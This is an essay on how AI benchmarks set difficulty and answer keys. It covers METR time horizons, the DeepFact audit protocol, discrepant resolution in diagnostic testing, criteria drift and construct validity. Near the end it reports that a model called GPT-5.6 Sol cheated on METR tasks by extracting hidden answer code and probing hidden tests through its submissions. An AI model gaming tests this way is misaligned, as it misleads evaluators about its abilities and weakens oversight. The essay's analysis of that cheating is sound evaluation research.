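In one of METR's experiments, improving a model's results lowered its score. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. When METR counted it as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. Its real failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

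METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Leaving out tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public cut the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, the model's developer, said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop was due to a few tasks to which the model was well suited.

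METR says on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection. Measuring stronger models requires longer tasks, but the human times for those tasks are the most expensive to check.

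### Difficulty from people and difficulty from models

METR's human times originate independently of AI results, because a task would take people just as long if no AI system had ever attempted it. ECI estimates benchmark difficulties from the scores of the models it ranks. As a result, if the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) doubled for every model on every test, Epoch's fit would lower the benchmarks' difficulties and leave every model's ECI unchanged. But METR's horizons would all rise, doubling for models with a β of 1.

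Which result is better depends on why the odds doubled. If all the developers had improved their models, METR's scale would show the improvement and ECI would not. If the answers had leaked to every model, ECI would be unaffected, while METR's scale would show progress that had not happened. Usually the improvement or leak affects only some models, and then both scales change.

ECI does take some things from outside the fit, including the choice of benchmarks and their answer keys. The fit cannot correct a key, so a benchmark with many wrong answers in its key looks harder, as FrontierMath did before Epoch corrected it.

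METR's use of human time to measure difficulty has a different weakness, because a task that takes a person a long time may be easy for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time precisely measured difficulty for a model, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most of these tasks.

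*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI. The conversion is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's method keeps the human times but uses the models' results to revise the difficulty those times imply.

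### Whether equal distances mean equal progress

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a ten-point gain should multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7, whatever its starting score, and researchers can test whether it does.

No pattern of successes and failures can show whether a rise in METR's time horizon from 1 hour to 2 is the same gain in capability as a rise from 8 hours to 16. The two rises are equal on a logarithmic scale, but in hours the second is eight times as large. METR's formula can be written with logarithms or without them, as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), and gives the same predictions either way. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar objection to ECI, comparing it to IQ, where the modelling assumptions dictate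 the size of the intervals.

The same essay warns against treating the two scales as independent evidence. Both show faster progress since 2024, but they may share a distortion because benchmarks depend substantially on the models that exist when people write them. Models also have more than one kind of capability to measure. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version restricted to software engineering. Truong and Koyejo point out that quite different underlying structures can produce the same responses, so the data alone cannot establish what a test measures.

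### Comparing old models with new ones

Suppose an old AI model scores 50% on an old test and a new one scores 50% on a new test. If each test is treated as having a single difficulty, then under the Rasch model each AI model's ability equals the difficulty of the test it took. So the two scores alone can't show whether the new model is much stronger and took a much harder test, or is no better than the old one and took an equally hard test.

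We can compare the two tests' difficulties by giving both tests to a third model. If it scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, its ability is one point above the old test's difficulty and one point below the new test's. The new test is therefore two points harder, and the new model two points stronger. Epoch links its benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Items that appear in both tests can also link them, as long as leaked answers have not made those items easier in the meantime.

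In principle METR needs neither, because human time connects one set of tasks to another. In practice the connection is loose. Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, including the human times of 26. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before:

| | Earlier tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
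| GPT-5's horizon as a multiple of GPT-4's | 16 | 59 |

METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimates are uncertain, but dividing GPT-5's later value by GPT-4's earlier one would give 25, a ratio measured on neither set of tasks. Rescoring both models avoids this. It also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

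Rescoring is not always possible. Some older models were no longer publicly available, and rescoring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR kept the earlier values for those three when it calculated the trend since 2019. The doubling time was 196 days, as before, but the oldest part of that trend is still based on the old tasks.

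## Correcting the answer key when the evaluated system disagrees with it

When a strong model fails an item, benchmark makers have a reason to inspect the answer key. A fact-checking program that rejects a label can also cite the research behind its verdict, which a person can then compare with the case for the label. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a benchmark on this idea. Any program that takes the test may dispute the key, and the benchmark's makers correct the key before scoring the program.

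The programs fact-check deep research reports, which are long surveys that an AI system writes after searching the web. Each item is one sentence from a report. The fact-checker decides whether published research supports the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. For scoring, Huang and colleagues combine the last two answers as "unsupported".

### The audit-then-score protocol

For each sentence, the key contains a label and a rationale, which explains the label and gives the evidence for it. Huang and colleagues call their procedure audit-then-score. One round works like this:

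1. The fact-checker judges every sentence and gives a rationale for each verdict.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label in the key, it submits the verdict and rationale as a challenge.
3. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another AI program, compares the two rationales and accepts the challenge if the new one has better evidence or reasoning.
4. The benchmark's makers put the accepted verdicts and rationales into a new version of the key.
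5. They score the fact-checker's verdicts against the new version.

One report in the study claimed that the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred an injection against HIV to a daily pill. Suppose the key labels this claim "supported" because the report cites a press release. A fact-checker could object that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and that the press release does not mention the trial. An auditor who confirmed both points would change the label, and the fact-checker would get credit for a verdict that the old key marked wrong. But if the fact-checker had also accepted the claim, it would not have submitted a challenge, and the false label would have stayed.

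Much of this is what a coherentist would recommend, since a label keeps its place only while its rationale holds up against its rivals.

### Specialists with and without challengers

Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in the fields they would check, such as control theory, education and public health. Each expert wrote six research questions, and AI systems wrote reports on them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test set has 621 claims from 15 of these reports.

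To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They created 120 of these by altering a sentence to make it false. The other 23 were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a language model and then a human reader had compared with the cited source. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but not which claims were tests.

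The experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden items when working alone. They then audited challenges from three fact-checkers in turn, without knowing how good each one was. Two of the three were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own program.

| Round | Fact-checker that challenged the key | Experts' accuracy on the hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
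| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time. Some of the improvement may come from the experts looking at difficult claims a second or third time, whether or not they saw a fact-checker's evidence. Afterwards the researchers revealed the hidden items and how they had made them, and the experts confirmed all but one of the answers (99.3%).

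### Who corrected whom

Huang and colleagues also report how often the experts and the fact-checker corrected or misled each other. Their percentages match the first audit and correspond to these numbers of hidden items:

| Expert alone | Fact-checker | Items | Expert after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | Right on all 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Right on 32, wrong on 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | Right on 19, wrong on 4 |
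| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | Wrong on all 16 |

The experts changed their minds 80% of the time when the program was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer 83% of the time when they were right and it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. This supports the researchers' view that people can be much better at judging between two arguments than at checking a difficult claim from scratch.

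The experts didn't correct any of the 16 items that both they and the fact-checker had got wrong. Those items make up more than half of the 28 errors that remained after the first audit. Later fact-checkers could expose them only by giving a different answer.

### How often to audit and how to prevent drift

Auditing every challenge takes a lot of work, so Huang and colleagues used the recorded results to calculate what accuracy on the hidden items would have been if the experts had audited only a random share of the challenges. After three rounds, it would have been 76.2% with a quarter audited, 85.3% with half, 89.5% with three quarters and 90.9% with all of them. They also tried accepting a challenge only when a human and an AI auditor both approved it. This raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, a difference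 of one item.

The researchers plan to leave most future audits to AI programs. In their tests, an AI auditor that chose between its own verdict and another program's was more accurate than the other program alone, whichever of the two was stronger. But they recognise that repeated audits could gradually fit the key to the reasoning style or search habits of the programs involved. They therefore plan several safeguards:

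- They keep every version of the key with a list of changes, and report each score with the version it used.
- They start an audit only if the new fact-checker is more accurate on the hidden items than the current key.
- They watch the key's accuracy on the hidden items for signs of decline.
- Experts audit the key again once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, or about 47 of the 944 claims in the whole benchmark.

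The revisable key therefore depends on a set of answers that the researchers hold fixed. Without the hidden items, they would know that the experts had changed many labels, but not whether the changes were improvements. The hidden items are still open to correction, since the experts disputed one of them. But the researchers settled their answers before the audits and had reasons for them that did not depend on the audits' results, which is enough for a moderate foundationalist.

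### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Accuracy on the hidden items is a good guide to accuracy on ordinary claims only if the items resemble those claims. Collins raised the same condition about testing Weber's detectors with electrostatic pulses. Huang and colleagues tried to meet this condition by first studying the mistakes AI systems make in real reports, then planting errors of the same kinds.

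| Kind of error | A planted example | A natural example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil swap places, so that each gets credit for the other's finding. | The report attributes a result to the PILLAR trial before the trial has finished. |
| Analysing evidence | The share of soil bacteria with a resistance gene changes from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. | The report gives separate effects for positive and negative emotions, although the study treated them as one. |
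| Generalising | Perseverance becomes the main factor in language learners' listening scores instead of one of several. | The report calls reinforcement learning the most promising way to schedule construction projects in changing conditions. |

The first two planted examples are convincing imitations, because in both columns a reader can find the mistake by opening the right source. For the claim about construction projects, however, the expert looked through recent surveys, found none that established it, and judged it "inconclusive". An error like that is difficult to plant, because researchers have to be sure that the altered sentence is unsupported, which is easiest when one source shows it.

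The researchers also cannot plant a mistake they don't recognise. If everyone in a field believes something false, the experts, the fact-checkers and the people who write the hidden items will probably all accept it. But the researchers may have made their planted errors unusually subtle, while some natural errors are crude inventions. So it is unclear whether 90.9% is too high or too low for the ordinary claims.

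About 84% of the hidden items are unsupported, compared with 27% of the test claims that the researchers had not altered. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would score 84% on the hidden items, much better than the experts did alone, but only 27% on the unaltered claims. So part of the experts' improvement could come from becoming more suspicious of every claim, which would make their labels for ordinary claims worse. Measuring accuracy separately on the planted errors and the true claims would show whether this happened.

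### Why the system's score comes out too high

Correcting an answer key can make the key more accurate but a particular system's score less accurate. This can happen even if every item has two possible answers and the auditor is always right, when the auditor sees only the items on which the system and the key disagree.

On each of those items, either the system or the key is right. If the system is right, the auditor corrects the key and the system gains a point. If the key is right, nothing changes. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so the auditor never sees the item and the system keeps a point it did not earn. After the audit, the system has a point for every right answer and every shared error:

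score after the audit = true accuracy + rate of shared error

Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and the system's true accuracy is 80%. If their errors are independent, the system will be wrong on about 20 of those 100 items. If the system shares half the key's errors, it will be wrong on 50 of them.

| | Independent errors | Half the key's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 750 |
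| Only the system right | 80 | 50 |
| Only the key right | 180 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Score before the audit | 74% | 80% |
| Score after the audit | 82% | 85% |

If the system's errors are independent of the key's, the audit improves the score, moving it from 6 points too low to 2 points too high. If the system shares half the key's errors, the score is right before the audit, because the points lost to a wrong key happen to equal the points gained from shared errors. The audit removes only the losses, leaving the score 5 points too high. In general, the score before the audit is the true accuracy minus the key's error rate plus twice the rate of shared error. The audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if the system shares less than a third of the key's errors.

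Real auditors make mistakes too, and these can inflate the measured accuracy of the system being evaluated. DeepFact's hidden items, for which the researchers know the right answers, show this effect. In the first audit, the fact-checker was right on 104 of the 143 items, or 72.7%. It agreed with the experts' original labels on only 80, or 55.9%, but with their audited labels on 116, or 81.1%. Those 116 included 96 items on which both were right, 16 errors they had shared from the start and four items on which the fact-checker had misled an expert. The audit made the experts' labels much better, but using them as the answer key would have overstated the fact-checker's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The researchers cannot check for this on ordinary claims, where they have only the audited labels.

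### How other systems fare on the corrected key

In the example where the system shares half the key's errors, a perfect auditor cuts the key's errors from 100 to 50, but the system also makes all 50 that remain. Suppose a rival is also right 80% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the key's. It matches about 760 of the corrected key's 950 right labels and 10 of its 50 wrong ones, so it scores 77%. The first system scores 85%, although the two are equally accurate.

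This unfairness mostly disappears if the rival can challenge the key too. The rival is right on about 40 of the 50 items whose answers are still wrong, so the auditor corrects those. Both systems then score about 81% on the newest version. Audit-then-score can therefore work well with a series of challengers, as long as they make different mistakes and the benchmark's makers rescore earlier challengers. Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much each new challenger adds.

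Huang and colleagues' own comparison of fact-checkers has this problem. DeepFact-Eval challenged the key in the second and third audits. The researchers then used the resulting key to compare DeepFact-Eval with other programs, most of which had no chance to challenge the key. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4%, and the best of the others scored 69.1%. The researchers did not run further audits because none of the other programs had outscored DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items.

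Suppose the final key is wrong on 9% of ordinary claims, as it was on the hidden items. If DeepFact-Eval made all the same mistakes, its score would be 9 points too high. A rival that was right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would get a score about 4 points too low. In this extreme case, the key's errors would account for most of the 14-point gap. The actual effect is presumably much smaller, and the results on the hidden items are separate evidence that DeepFact-Eval is better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

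### Discrepant resolution in chlamydia testing

Medical researchers had met the same problem decades earlier. Laboratories used to test for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, by trying to grow it from a specimen in a cell culture. A positive culture is nearly always right, but culture misses some infections. In the 1980s and 1990s companies developed tests that seemed to be more sensitive, meaning they found a larger share of infections. When a new test was positive and the culture negative, the new test could easily be right.

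Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, report that laboratories usually ran a further test on specimens of this kind and reclassified a person as infected if it confirmed the new test's result. In the full version, called discrepant resolution, researchers recheck all the disagreements, change the reference results accordingly and rescore the new test.

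In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, Alonzo and Pepe (1998) illustrate discrepant resolution with data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an enzyme immunoassay, which detects the bacterium's antigens (molecules that antibodies bind to). When the new test and culture disagreed, the researchers settled the result with PCR, which copies the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. Alonzo and Pepe compare discrepant resolution with a composite standard, which counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows.

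| Standard | Infections according to the standard | Found by the new test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 87.0% |
| Culture, with PCR for the 10 disagreements | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |
| Culture or PCR positive | 29 | 24 | 82.8% |

The composite standard required PCR on all 301 specimens with a negative culture, including 294 that the new test had also found negative. PCR was positive for two of those 294. Discrepant resolution had counted those two people as healthy because culture and the new test had both missed their infections. The composite standard also counts one person with a positive culture but a negative PCR as infected.

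Infections are rare in this group, so each of the two positives among the 294 specimens has a large effect on sensitivity. If nine had been positive instead of two, the new test's sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

According to Alonzo and Pepe, laboratories had used discrepant resolution since at least 1984, and the first published concerns appeared in 1996. Hadgu (2000) stated the objection in the title of *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*. McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called the method biased in favour of the test under evaluation and was surprised by how often people used it. But comparing a new test with culture alone is also biased, and Alonzo and Pepe report that Green and colleagues found situations in which discrepant resolution is less biased than that comparison. This fits the 1,000-item example, where the audit improved the score as long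 as the system shared few of the key's errors.

### The FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before companies can sell them, advises against discrepant resolution. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a person has a condition, and requires that this method not use the new test's result. If experts have to construct a reference standard, the FDA wants them to do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens.

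The guidance gives an example with 220 people. The new test is right about 212 of them, or 96.4%. It agrees with an older, imperfect test on 211, including seven people about whom both are wrong. A perfect third test then resolves the nine disagreements, eight of them in favor of the new test. Once the older test's results are corrected to match, the new test appears to be right about 219 people, or 99.5%, which is its 212 right answers plus the seven shared errors, as the formula predicts. The effect on sensitivity is larger. The new test detects 44 of the 51 people who have the condition, or 86%, but after the correction it appears to detect 45 of 46, or 98%.

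The FDA also points out that the third test does not have to be accurate to raise the new test's apparent agreement. Even a coin toss would raise it, because rechecking can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. In the example with 1,000 items and independent errors, the system and the key disagree on 260. An auditor who tossed a coin for each would change about 130 labels to the system's answer, raising the system's score from 74% to 87%, which is higher than the 82% it would get from a perfect auditor. A rise in a system's score after an audit is therefore no evidence that the auditor chose the right labels.

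If no reference standard exists and experts cannot construct one, the FDA recommends reporting how often the new test agrees with the older one, and calling this agreement rather than accuracy. It also recommends separate figures for people who tested positive and people who tested negative on the older test, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement on a rare condition.

Practice has changed only in part. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) investigated disagreements but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, used a third test only when the new test and the reference disagreed. The majority result then became the standard, so the new test's own result helped determine the standard used to measure its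 accuracy.

### Rechecking a sample of the agreements

The FDA's remedy is to apply the reference standard to a random sample of the agreements as well as to all the disagreements. In the example where the system shares half the key's errors, there are 200 disagreements and 800 agreements. Auditing only the disagreements gives the system a score of 85%. Suppose the developer also has a random sample of 160 agreements audited, and the system and the key are both wrong on 10 of them. That rate of 6.25% suggests about 50 shared errors among the 800 agreements. Subtracting these from the 850 answers scored as correct leaves 800, for an estimated accuracy of 80%, which matches the system's true accuracy.

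She has to scale up the sample result in this way. If she corrected only the 10 wrong labels she had found, the score would fall only to 84%, because she would still be treating the other 640 agreements as correct. The estimate also depends on which items happen to be sampled. With 6 or 14 errors in the sample instead of 10, it would be 82% or 78%. Sampling removes the systematic error but leaves this random error, which a larger sample would reduce.

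Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed how to calculate such estimates and their margins of error. In their invented example, 3,000 people take a new test and an imperfect reference test, and a perfect test then rechecks 200 people from each of the four combinations of results. Judged by the reference test alone, the new test finds 90% of cases. Weighting each sample by the size of its group raises the estimate to 95.6%. This method takes 800 rechecks, compared with about 1,450 for the same precision without sorting people first. Discrepant resolution on the same figures would give about 98.6%, which is too high but closer to 95.6% than the original 90% is. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that either the original estimate or the one from discrepant resolution is always worse.

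A random sample consists of ordinary cases, so it avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones, which hidden known-answer items raise. But someone still has to recognise the right answer, and DeepFact's experts could not be relied on to do this alone, since they had been right on only 60.8% of the hidden items. If they rechecked a claim on which they and the fact-checker agreed, they would have no opposing argument and might well repeat any mistake they had made. A useful recheck would need better evidence than the original label, such as judgments from several specialists with more time or from a fact-checker that makes different mistakes. When nothing better is available, the FDA's advice about reporting agreement applies to AI systems too.

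The sample also has to be random with respect to the system's answers, unlike the often-failed problems that OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified.

### The rescoring of SciFact

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an existing benchmark that pairs scientific claims with summaries of research papers. The key records whether each summary supports or refutes the claim. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the key on 159 of 188 items, or 84.6%. After an audit of the 29 disagreements, the researchers estimated its accuracy at 94.7%, or 178 out of 188. The 178 consists of:

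- 159 agreements, which nobody rechecked
- 12 disagreements in which the auditors decided that the summary did not justify the key's label
- 7 of the other 17 disagreements, an extrapolation from 10 that experts could settle, in which they preferred DeepFact-Eval's reasoning four times

The audit found real faults in the key. One item claims that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, and the key marks this claim as supported by the summary. But the summary reports no convincing association only for common variants of the gene, and it mentions a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and the reviewer agreed.

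In other cases, the fact-checker's verdict and the key may be answers to different questions. One claim is that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults. The key correctly marks this claim as supported by the summary. DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The key is right if the benchmark is meant to test whether a program can tell what a summary supports, but there is a good case for DeepFact-Eval's verdict if the test is about what the research as a whole supports.

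The 12 disagreements are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a summary does not justify the label "supported", the label lacks a good reason, but the claim could still be true. If DeepFact-Eval gets credit only for the four disagreements that experts settled in its favour, its score is 163 out of 188, or 86.7%.

Even if DeepFact-Eval deserves all 19 extra points, its 94.7% score also counts as correct any items that both it and the key got wrong. The audit does not measure these shared errors, because they would all be among the 159 agreements. Experts could estimate them by examining 40 of those items, chosen at random, as carefully as they examined the disagreements. If DeepFact-Eval and the key were both wrong on two of the 40, that would suggest about eight shared errors in total, and the accuracy estimate would fall from 94.7% to about 90%.

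## Grading criteria that change during grading

The disagreement over SciFact's item on medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was about what "supported" should mean, so more research would not have settled it. Someone has to define "supported" before anyone can say which label is wrong.

Correcting a label that misapplies a criterion is different from changing the criterion. The laboratories in Lyon and Leeds count a melon as ripe if it has at least 10% sugar. If a technician misreads 13% as 8% and records "unripe", the label is wrong, and so is any score that relied on it. If a laboratory instead raises the threshold to 12% because shoppers like sweeter fruit, a melon with 11% sugar goes from ripe to unripe although nobody made a mistake. Scores under the old threshold are still valid for that threshold, but people can't compare them with scores under the new one.

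Sometimes the criterion doesn't determine whether something passes. A melon is usually sweeter in the middle than near the rind, so the same melon might pass or fail depending on where the technician takes the juice. If nobody has specified where to take it, choosing the middle fills a gap in the criterion.

### Fourteen kinds of Martian ground

Högberg and colleagues describe two sets of labels for the same pictures of Mars. Researchers trained a program to sort the surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They also assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a program trained on those was right 92% of the time.

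Merging classes tends to raise accuracy even if the program learns nothing. Suppose a program labels 100 pixels and gets 74 right. If 18 of its 26 mistakes confuse types within the same broad class, merging those types makes the 18 answers correct and raises the score to 92%. If the answer key had only one class, every program would score 100%.

The higher figure is therefore no reason to prefer five classes. The maps were meant to help choose a landing site for a rover, so the choice of classes depends on what mission planners need to know. Merging terrain types does no harm if they are equally safe to drive on, but if one broad class contains both firm rock and deep sand, a map can score 92% without showing planners which ground is safe. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which key is right without knowing how people will use it. Either key could still contain ordinary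 mistakes, such as a patch of sand labelled as rock.

### People who revise their criteria as they grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, such as a word limit. The developer edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those grades.

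Nine people who build products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. Most of them worked with 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria.

One participant noticed that some outputs included "#Nike" while others had just "Nike". The model's instructions prohibited extracting hashtags but didn't specify whether it could use a name from a hashtag without the symbol. Of two other participants, one wanted Nike left out altogether and the other wanted it included without the symbol.

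Two participants loosened a clear criterion. They had at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns.

In both cases the criterion lost its independence of time, because people revised it after seeing the outputs. The hashtag question was a gap that the outputs happened to reveal, and a developer could fill it by considering who will read the list. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying. It may have been sensible if the original rule was stricter than the product needed. But if people relaxed the rule because the model kept breaking it, the criterion also lost its independence of justification, since the model's failures became part of the reason for accepting them.

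Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers, most of whom did the same task for less than an hour. The researchers doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs. They compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover common errors. Evaluators can limit the problem as a teacher can, by re-marking earlier work under the updated scheme.

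Later work supports the observation more than the strong conclusion. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that specialists and lay users changed their criteria while reviewing outputs. Some themes became less common among the new criteria, possibly because concrete examples had narrowed people's attention. The paper does not determine how much of the change was genuine drift and how much was a response to quirks of those outputs. If it was mostly a response to quirks, criteria from one batch may not suit the next batch well.

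Rewriting a criterion also has less effect than expected when the evaluator is a language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the reply the same. The judge model should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked them, so a few may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. A developer who changes a criterion and gets similar scores therefore can't assume the change was unimportant, because the judge may not have applied the new criterion.

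Clearer grading criteria can make judges agree more without making their grades more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when an AI system clarified grading criteria without using human labels, judge models agreed more with each other but no more with people than before.

### Items with several defensible ratings

For some outputs, a careful person may find two different ratings reasonable. A joke about a politician could be toxic under one reading of the instructions and acceptable under another. Most rating tasks still require a single label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this requirement affects the selection of judge models.

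Suppose people and two judge models rate 100 replies, and everyone first says which labels they consider reasonable:

| Replies | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 30 | Either | Either | Not toxic |
| 40 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 10 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |

Judge A interprets every reply exactly as people do. Suppose people and judges must choose a single label for each reply, and on the 30 doubtful replies people choose "not toxic" while judge A chooses "toxic". Judge A then agrees with people on 70 replies and judge B on 90, so judge B looks better. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would do much better with judge A, which identifies the same 50 replies as people do. Judge B misses 30 of those 50 and removes 10 harmless replies.

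The single labels don't contain enough information to show this. If 40% of people choose "toxic", the share who would accept that label could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that ratings of this kind are compatible with infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion, unless raters are told what to do when several labels seem right.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine judge models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen for their agreement with single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' own method. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity under single labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

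These rankings depend partly on an assumption about how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The judges gave both kinds of rating, but the existing human data contained only single labels, so the researchers tried a range of values for this rate. The judges are also old models. The result shows that single labels can mislead badly, but it doesn't show how often they do, though the cause would be the same with newer judges.

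Benchmark makers can address this with fairly little work by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it, or by asking people to mark every label they find reasonable. For benchmarks that already have single labels, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. An answer key can then record that two labels are defensible without accepting every label. In the example, people consider 50 replies simply "not toxic", so calling any of those toxic is still a mistake.

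### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol got three very different time horizons from the same attempts at METR's tasks. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

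METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, more than 23 times as long. If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is that wide because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks.

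If METR overlooks a case in which the model read the hidden answer, it has misapplied its criterion. Whether such a case should count as success depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to show whether the model can write the software, a copied answer is little evidence either way. Counting it as success would give credit for a different skill, but counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task without copying. For someone worried about models that break out of their restrictions, finding the hidden code could be the more important result.

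METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. Coherentists describe this kind of reasoning, in which a doubtful result has to fit with other evidence. Some of those other results came from OpenAI, so they were not independent of the developer.

### Construct validity

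The disagreement over cheating is about the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. A test of programming ability and a test of getting past restrictions would score the same attempt differently. Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as intelligence and anxiety, for which no single observation gives the right answer. In their influential paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers justify a test with a theory of the construct that predicts how scores should relate to other observations.

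An anxiety test, for example, should give higher scores to people waiting for surgery than to the same people on holiday. If it doesn't, the test may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong about when people are anxious, or the experiment may have been badly run. Researchers can revise either the test or the theory, so both change as results come in.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with Alfred Binet's intelligence test. People first valued the test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and would have discarded it otherwise. Later, when a child scored very highly and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists did not conclude that the test had failed, because they had come to trust it more than teachers' opinions, just as people came to trust thermometers more than their own sense of hot and cold.

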